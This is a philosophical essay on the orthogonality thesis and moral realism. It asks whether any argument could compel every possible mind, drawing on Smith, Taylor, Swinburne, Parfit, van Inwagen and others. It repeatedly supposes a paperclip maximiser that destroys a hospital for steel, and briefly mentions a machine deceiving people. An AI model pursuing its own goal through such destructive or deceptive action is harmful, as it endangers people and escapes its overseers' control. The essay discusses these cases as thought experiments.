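A paperclip maximiser can know a lot about ethics. Imagine one that has read every work of moral philosophy, says that murder is wrong, can explain why, and gets full marks in an ethics examination. It accepts every true moral sentence, if there are any, but still melts down a hospital to make paperclips from the steel.

Smith held that anyone who judges an action to be right is motivated to do it, unless they are practically irrational. He could therefore say that the machine doesn't really judge murder to be wrong. Perhaps it uses "wrong" to mean "what humans call wrong", just as an atheist can say that an act is a sin without believing in sin. Smith compares people who use moral words correctly without being motivated to act accordingly to someone blind from birth who uses colour words reliably with the help of a device. Philosophers disagree about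 whether the blind person has fully mastered the words, and Smith thinks it would beg the question to assume that reliable use is enough for mastery.

Alternatively, he could grant that the machine judges murder to be wrong and call it irrational. Philosophers who think moral judgement needn't motivate would call it an *amoralist*, an agent that knows what is wrong and doesn't care. Whether moral judgement must motivate is a serious dispute about the meaning of moral words, but the hospital is destroyed either way, so the moral argument has not compelled the machine to act differently.

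An argument might also compel the machine's belief without compelling its actions. If the machine believes that murder is wrong because it followed an argument, the argument has compelled its belief, but the machine may still not act on it. In 1998, Bostrom doubted whether a being that recognised good and bad would act accordingly, and his doubt applies quite well to this machine.

### Whether intelligence would discover the good

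A blunter argument against the orthogonality thesis starts from moral realism. It has these premises:

1. Some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what they are.
3. A fully rational mind pursues what it knows to be worth pursuing.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends the argument that a sufficiently intelligent and rational mind would pursue the good, using Parfit's man as an example of someone who would change if he were more rational. Its author is 85% confident of moral realism, the argument's first premise, but only about 50% confident that the orthogonality thesis is false. If the thesis could be false only because this argument is sound, the chance that the other two premises are true given moral realism is about 0.50/0.85, or 59%.

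The essay supports the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. The author argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. It couldn't see or touch either of these facts, so the author sees no reason why moral facts should be beyond it. The author also thinks that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can equally imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we would expect a mind that was good at reasoning in general to get evolution right.

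In the comments, a reader answered the comparison with an example from geometry. For centuries, people took it for granted that two lines parallel to a third are parallel to each other, until mathematicians found consistent geometries in which they aren't. Perhaps our moral assumptions are similar, and an intelligent machine could start from different ones without contradicting itself. A realist can reply that only one set of moral assumptions is true, but the machine would need something other than consistency to tell which.

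The third premise is harder to defend. If "fully rational" means good at reasoning about facts and achieving one's aims, the premise is exactly what defenders of the thesis deny. If it also means caring about what is good, the premise is true, but a mind could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational. The author regards skill in pursuing aims as one part of a general ability to reason and expects the rest to come with it, but a mind that could find out what is good would not obviously be motivated by it.

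Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom the essay quotes, argues more cautiously. He finds it strange that a machine could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use that knowledge to question its own directive. He accepts that this is possible and denies only that it is trivial. He also says that if you believe the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, you can't regard education as a means of moral improvement.

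A commenter disagreed about education, arguing that a child who learns that stealing hurts people may stop because the child already cares whether people get hurt, while a psychopath who learns the same thing may not. The essay replies that even clever psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that few people have fully understood the arguments against selfishness. This may be right about psychopaths, but we can't infer much from them about a machine that doesn't fear pain.

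### Goals that change as a mind learns

Taylor attacks the orthogonality thesis without assuming moral facts exist. She rejects both its strong form and the opposite view, *diagonality*, under which all final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks goals and intelligence are *oblique*, meaning that greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants but doesn't make every agent want the same thing.

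One of her arguments is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. In her example, two agents have different beliefs but make the same choices because their values differ in a way that compensates. Suppose Nora thinks the chance of a flood is 20%. She values staying at home at 100 without a flood and 0 with one, and the hotel at 90 either way. Nadia gives a flood twice Nora's odds, which makes its probability 1/3, but cares half as much about everything that happens if there is one.

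| | Nora | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Value of the hotel if there is a flood | 90 | 45 |
| Expected utility of staying | 80 | 66.7 |
| Expected utility of the hotel | 90 | 75 |

Nadia's expected utility for any option is Nora's divided by 1.2, so they always make the same choice. We can't tell from their choices which of them thinks the flood is more likely and which cares about it more. Since beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, and beliefs change as a mind becomes more intelligent, Taylor doubts that values would stay fixed.

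She considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and I think she is right. Nora and Nadia behave alike until they learn something that they would interpret differently. We can also ask how each would bet on the weather in a city where she has nothing else at stake.

A better argument concerns the concepts an agent uses to represent its goals. Suppose a physician's final goal is to preserve her patients' vital spirit, and biology then convinces her that there is no such thing. She can't carry on exactly as before, even though no moral argument has persuaded her to change. She may decide that she had always wanted to keep her patients' cells working, or to keep them conscious. Taylor thinks that more intelligent agents will keep having to revise their concepts like this, and knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into a new understanding of the world.

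An argument about plain facts can therefore change what an agent pursues, a possibility that the simple picture in decision theory leaves out. But it doesn't bring agents to the same goal. When two physicians stop believing in the vital spirit, one may settle on preserving cells and the other on preserving consciousness. They will then disagree about a patient in a permanent coma more sharply than they did before.

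Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are only about 3 degrees apart, where 0 would mean complete convergence and 90 complete independence, though she admits it isn't clear what the number measures. A commenter on *The Obliqueness Thesis* suspected 60, and argued that the weak orthogonality thesis is compatible with everything she says, because an intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal that it can express in realistic concepts. Taylor herself says agents like the paperclip maximiser seem possible and coherent, and gives this as a reason for rejecting diagonality.

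### Selection against narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor in expecting goals to change in one direction, but concedes even more to Yudkowsky. The essay grants that no core of reasonableness takes over a mind when it hears the right moral argument, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. Its claim is about the minds that arise, improve themselves and survive competition. Following the English philosopher Nick Land, the author expects competition to favour those that value intelligence itself.

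A paperclip maximiser has to redefine "paperclip" whenever its understanding of physics changes, preserve its goal each time it improves its own design, and hold off rivals that don't have to do this extra work. The author expects the work to put it at a disadvantage eventually. On this account, the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom describe as useful means, such as acquiring resources and abilities, gradually become ends in themselves.

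Even a small handicap would matter over time. Suppose that half of a population of machines want paperclips and half want greater intelligence, and that in each generation the paperclip machines produce 1% fewer successors than the others. After 1,000 generations, there would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclip machines for every rival, or about one for every 23,000.

This is a good reason to expect few paperclip machines in such a world, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. An argument lacks universal reach if even one possible mind is never moved by it. Competition also changes which minds exist without persuading any of them, much as Nozick's fatal reverberations would have done. The paperclip machines that die out still want paperclips at the end, and the survivors didn't come to value intelligence by considering an argument for it.

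It is also uncertain how general the tendency is. A commenter pointed out that ants have been enormously successful with very little intelligence, and suggested that a world of machines that can easily copy themselves might favour huge numbers of simple ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

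According to the essay, the crux is whether a machine with a narrow goal might win early and eliminate all its rivals. The essay answers that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't predict. But a paperclip maximiser already has a reason to be intelligent, because intelligence helps it make paperclips. Without competitors, it could go on valuing intelligence only as a means for as long as its repairs worked. The essay concedes that its argument would be much less comforting if a machine fixed a narrow goal in place before competition had any effect.

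## Whether truth and morality need arguments that convince everyone

Some people take a machine that could never be argued into kindness as evidence that kindness isn't really good. Their reasoning needs two premises:

1. No argument would persuade every possible mind that cruelty is wrong.
2. If it were a fact that cruelty is wrong, some argument would persuade every possible mind of it.

If both premises are true, it is not a fact that cruelty is wrong. The first is probably true, since for any argument, somebody could build a mind that rejects it. The second is much more doubtful.

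### The age of the earth

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Hallquist challenged the second premise by applying it to subjects where few people doubt that there are facts. It used to disturb him that some young-earth creationists might keep believing that God made the earth a few thousand years ago, whatever evidence they saw and however long they lived. He isn't sure that any real person is like this, but he is sure that some possible minds are. If we replace "cruelty is wrong" with "the earth is billions of years old", the same reasoning implies that there is no fact about the earth's age. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up the second premise, and without it the argument doesn't show that there is no fact about whether cruelty is wrong.

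The second premise also undermines itself if we apply it to everything. Some possible mind would never accept that every fact has an argument that persuades everyone, so by its own standard the premise isn't a fact.

Hallquist's argument doesn't show that there are moral facts. Some minds could never be persuaded that coffee tastes better than tea, and there may well be no fact about that. A mind could dissent whether or not there is a fact, so moral realists and their opponents both need other arguments.

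### A demon who answers every question

One possible view is that dissent persists only because we have no certain way to find out what is true. In an online dispute about this, one participant imagined a procedure that could determine whether any statement was true, and thought that an argument based on it would convince anything, even a rock. Since no such procedure seems to exist, the participant concluded that we have to create truth for ourselves.

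Others replied that a procedure achieves nothing unless something carries it out. Long multiplication always gives the right answer, but nobody can use it to teach a rock that 12 × 12 = 144. One critic then imagined an all-knowing demon who answers any question within a minute. You could ask the demon whether there are infinitely many primes and be certain of getting the right answer, but you still couldn't convince a rock of that answer.

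The rock isn't a mind, but the program that reverses its own favourable verdicts illustrates the same point. It could ask the demon the question, receive the answer "yes", and end up unconvinced because its extra code reverses the verdict. The second premise would therefore be false even in the demon's world, where anybody can look up any fact, including any moral facts there are, but no argument is universally compelling.

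### What sane minds would agree about

The most popular reply to Hallquist considered only sufficiently sane and intelligent minds, which suggests a more plausible second premise: given enough evidence, every such mind would come to believe any fact. The stubborn creationist is no longer a counterexample, because he presumably isn't sane in this sense, but a sane paperclip maximiser would still never come to value life or justice.

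This is a better argument against moral realism because it identifies a real difference between the two cases. As another commenter noted, a creationist will make false predictions about things like antibiotic resistance in bacteria, but a paperclip maximiser need not make any false predictions.

However, the reply moves from what minds believe to what they value. The machine might believe murder is wrong and not care. A third commenter pointed out that some clever people's lack of interest in mathematics is no evidence against its objectivity. Similarly, if all sane minds believed murder is wrong, they would have converged on a moral belief even if some of them committed murder.

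One commenter doubted that the machine's belief would really be about morality. Suppose humans had only ever spoken one language and called it "the Language". Aliens then arrive who use different words in a different order, and philosophers debate whether the aliens have the Language. They do if the phrase refers to languages in general, but not if it refers to our language.

"Morality" may be ambiguous in the same way. If it refers to human values, the machine can learn what is moral as a linguist learns the grammar of a language she never speaks. If it refers to values in general, the machine has its own morality, under which it should make paperclips. The machine and a human don't have contradictory beliefs about the same question on either reading. This removes the supposed failure to converge, but it doesn't help the realist much, because the realist has to show that there is one question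 both could answer correctly or incorrectly.

### A fair test of sanity

The reply to Hallquist also needs a definition of "sane" that doesn't settle the dispute in advance. A commenter asked whether defining sanity as a tendency to reach true conclusions would make the paperclip maximiser insufficiently sane, since it fails to reach true conclusions about morality.

Suppose a mind counts as sane if it scores at least 90% on an exam with 950 questions about plain facts and 50 about morality. A machine gets every factual question right and, if there are moral truths, every moral question wrong, so it scores 95%. If there are no moral truths, the examiners throw out the moral questions and it scores 100%. It passes either way. By this standard, a sane mind can be wrong about an entire subject, so its disagreement doesn't show that the subject has no facts.

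If a mind counts as sane only when it answers every question on a test correctly, all sane minds agree by definition about every truth the test covers, so their agreement is uninformative. The examiners would also have to know whether there are moral truths before they could decide whether a machine had passed. A lower pass mark allows wrong answers, so it gives us no reason to expect sane minds to agree about every fact.

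Another suggestion was to call a mind sane if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten one's values. A paperclip maximiser passes this test, but so does a flu virus, and somebody objected that a virus cannot be taught mathematics. Effectiveness also depends on the surroundings, since a counter-inductive mind, which expects past patterns to fail, would do well in a world where patterns kept breaking down.

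Judging beliefs by their practical effects favours opponents of moral realism, because a false moral belief need not make anyone less effective. But some factual mistakes are equally harmless. The number of dinosaurs alive at any given moment was either odd or even, and guessing wrong will never harm anyone.

A realist can make the related complaint that priors and values are held to different standards. One commenter asked why we should expect all rational agents to share one correct prior but let each have its own utility function. If we call an agent with a dogmatic prior unreasonable even though it obeys Bayes's rule, a realist may want to call Street's coherent eccentrics unreasonable because of their values.

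This complaint can be partly answered. Bad priors often lead to failed predictions, which other people can observe, and nobody has found a comparable test for values. We also know that a count made at the time would settle the question about the dinosaurs, even though we can't get one. A moral realist should be able to say what would settle a dispute between two well-informed agents with different values. The lack of an agreed answer is a reason to doubt moral realism, but it is far from a refutation.

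Living together might also push minds towards similar values. A commenter proposed that any agents who share a society, can hurt or please one another, and have limited resources will need some sort of morality. Someone replied that this depends on how much power the agents have, since one far stronger than its neighbours might instead work out how heavily it could exploit them without ruining them. So even if most societies arrived at rules against theft, a powerful enough member might not need them.

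### What moral realism requires

Whether a dissenting mind threatens moral realism depends on what moral realists claim. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, defines it as the view that some moral propositions are true, and then considers three definitions of a morally good action:

1. It is important overall to do it.
2. It is important overall to do it for a reason that applies equally to every action of the same kind.
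3. It meets the second condition, and the reason comes from a principle that long reflection would show to be very probably true. The principle must also belong to a system that includes almost all of certain *moral fixed points*.

The fixed points are principles that almost everybody accepts, for example that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. Swinburne adds them because the second definition is too broad. Somebody might think it important that everyone stand on their head three times a day, but most of us would hesitate to call this a moral principle.

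He has in mind *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. John thinks killing is permissible in self-defence, in war, as a punishment for murder and in a duel over an insult. Mary agrees except about duels. She proposes a simpler principle, that people may kill only to prevent further killing or when a court punishes a killer. Her principle explains most of John's other judgements, so he has a reason to change his mind about duels.

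Swinburne hopes that human communities that reflected like this for centuries, and learned about one another's views, would reach nearly universal agreement. If they didn't, there would be two or more senses of "morally good" and as many senses of "moral realism". Suppose one community ended up condemning all assisted suicide and another permitting some of it. Each could be right in its own sense, and they would no longer contradict each other.

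He thinks this outcome is unlikely because moral systems already overlap so much. But he allows people to keep a judgement that conflicts with a simpler principle if they are confident enough in the judgement. Two communities with different firm convictions might therefore both reflect well and still reach different conclusions. Many realists would be unhappy with the conclusion that their dispute about suicide had become a dispute about the meaning of a word.

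Swinburne's view is about agreement among humans, so paperclip maximisers don't count against it. He also holds that moral beliefs always motivate whoever holds them. On that account, a machine that didn't care at all about murder would have no moral beliefs that could conflict with ours.

Other realists think that moral reasons have authority over every agent, regardless of what it wants or would accept after reflection. Parfit held that the concept of a reason is too basic to define in other words, and that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. On this view, a mind that can never be persuaded that it has such a reason is mistaken, as the creationist is.

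This makes realism independent of persuasion but raises the problem of how we know which reasons are real. Agony is an easy example because nearly everybody already wants to avoid it. If someone claims that every agent has a reason to stand on its head three times a day, whatever it wants, we need a way to tell that the claim is false. Defenders of reasons that don't depend on an agent's desires can't appeal to what all agents would accept, so they have to explain what else distinguishes real reasons from imaginary ones.

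| What a moral realist might claim | What a mind that no moral argument could persuade would show |
|---|---|
| Some moral claims are true | Nothing by itself |
| Human communities would agree after ideal reflection (Swinburne) | Nothing, unless whole communities remained divided |
| All fully rational agents would want the same things done (Smith) | The claim is false, if the mind is fully rational and still wants something different |
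| Some reasons bind every agent, whatever it wants (Parfit) | Nothing directly, since the mind may be mistaken |
| Moral truth moves every sufficiently intelligent mind that finds it (the young Yudkowsky) | The claim is false, if the mind is intelligent enough and knows the truth |

### Convincing an audience that has not made up its mind

Even if facts don't need arguments that convince everyone, people who argue still need some standard of success. Van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it would win over neutral listeners in an ideal debate. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2007) describes two stricter standards to which he prefers his own. One requires an irresistible argument from indisputable premises, and the other requires each debater to convert the opponent.

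Van Inwagen's chapter *The Problem of Evil* (2005) describes an imaginary debate between an atheist and a theist before an audience of agnostics who want the truth and don't mind which side has it. Everyone present is as intelligent, honest and patient as possible, and there is no time limit. The debaters only need premises that the agnostics will accept, so a stubborn opponent cannot defeat an argument merely by rejecting its premises.

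An argument can succeed by this standard and still have a false conclusion. Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* that the listeners come from a particular time and culture and share its common beliefs. Van Inwagen accepts that an argument that space is infinite might have convinced such an audience in the eighteenth century but might not convince one today.

No substantive philosophical argument succeeds by van Inwagen's standard, so Fischer and Tognazzini suggest counting an argument as successful if it makes the neutral listeners more inclined to accept its conclusion. An argument that raised their confidence from 50% to 60% would then be at least a modest success, even though it would not convince any of them.

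In *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, McGrath and Kelly raise a different problem, which Hu sets out step by step. Suppose somebody finds an obviously valid argument for an important philosophical conclusion, and all its premises are common knowledge. This argument should succeed if any philosophical argument does. But ideally rational listeners would already know the premises and have drawn the conclusion. None of them could be neutral about it, so the argument couldn't convert them and would fail by van Inwagen's standard.

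Hu replies that even a perfect logician may never have thought about two facts together. You might know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people put flowers on graves, but never have concluded that people put the reproductive organs of plants on graves. Ideal listeners can therefore learn something from an argument that brings together premises they already know.

McGrath and Kelly could answer that infinitely patient listeners would already have tried every combination of the facts they know. With 1,000 relevant facts, they would have to check 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 sets of three, which would be tedious but possible for them. Hu suggests that van Inwagen could stipulate that the listeners get unlimited time and patience only when the debate begins.

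That restriction saves the standard but seems added just to do so. It would be simpler to stop requiring a change of mind, as with the student who rereads Euclid's proof. We could instead ask whether an argument would produce or sustain belief in ideal listeners, including those who had already thought of it.

### Knockdown arguments

A standard of success can also concern what people ought to believe. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) first considers defining a knockdown argument as one that all experts accept. Van Inwagen seems to have used this test for Church's thesis, a claim about which procedures a computer could carry out. He stopped thinking there was a knockdown argument for the thesis when he learned that a distinguished mathematician, László Kalmár, doubted it. But bias could lead all the experts to accept a bad argument, and a good argument can fail the test because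 some experts have never heard of it.

Ballantyne instead calls an argument knockdown if it would be strongly irrational for anyone who understood it to reject its conclusion. He adds an exception for people who have good reason to doubt that they understood it. If a woman follows an argument perfectly but mistakenly believes, on excellent evidence, that she has just eaten a hallucinogenic cactus, it would be reasonable for her not to accept the conclusion.

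By this definition, an argument for a round earth can be knockdown even though some members of the Flat Earth Society understand it and remain unconvinced. If biased people reject such an argument, Ballantyne writes, complaints "should be lodged with the audience, not the argument". Knockdown arguments can also have false conclusions. He thinks nineteenth-century physicists probably had one for the existence of the ether, a substance thought to carry light. Einstein's work later led physicists to abandon the ether.

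Van Inwagen holds that geology has knockdown arguments and philosophy has none. Ballantyne finds this hard to defend, because established facts outside philosophy have philosophical consequences. For example, the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. One could object that historians simply assume the past is real, which philosophers dispute. Ballantyne answers that van Inwagen himself uses scientific discoveries as data for philosophy, so he can't easily separate science from philosophy.

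This route doesn't obviously lead to knockdown arguments in ethics. Peterson's date of birth entails that there was a past, but no date or measurement seems to entail that cruelty is wrong. A moral conclusion requires a moral premise, and a person who rejects the conclusion can usually reject the premise too. Parfit and Street disagree about whether it would be strongly irrational to reject "agony is bad".

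### Persuading every human

Yudkowsky concedes that some argument might compel every neurologically intact human, but this matters less to moral realism than it may seem. Such an argument might exploit a weakness in the human brain and persuade us all of something false. A moral claim could also be true even if no argument for it would convince everyone, just as the earth is old even though some people may be unable to give up the belief that it is young. Swinburne's realism does need broad agreement among humans, but only after centuries of careful reflection.

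Whether an argument persuades someone depends on much besides its quality. Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, divides persuasion into three stages. An argument has to reach people and get their attention, and they have to consider its source worth listening to before they examine what it says. Someone who dismisses a newspaper as dishonest may never examine its arguments, so we can learn little about them from his failure to be persuaded. She cites evidence that people often explain away challenges to firmly held beliefs and sometimes become more extreme after discussion. She also notes that other researchers, including Hugo Mercier and Alexander Coppock, think people regularly and competently revise their beliefs, even about politics.

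How much argument helps also depends on the subject. According to Dutilh Novaes, discussion among peers clearly helps groups solve problems that have a single right answer within an agreed framework, such as those in mathematics and logic. For questions of value, there is no conclusive evidence that argument reliably improves people's answers. This is roughly what we would expect from the reply to Hallquist. But improvement is also harder to measure when researchers have no agreed answers to compare with, and people who disagree about values often distrust each other before they start arguing.
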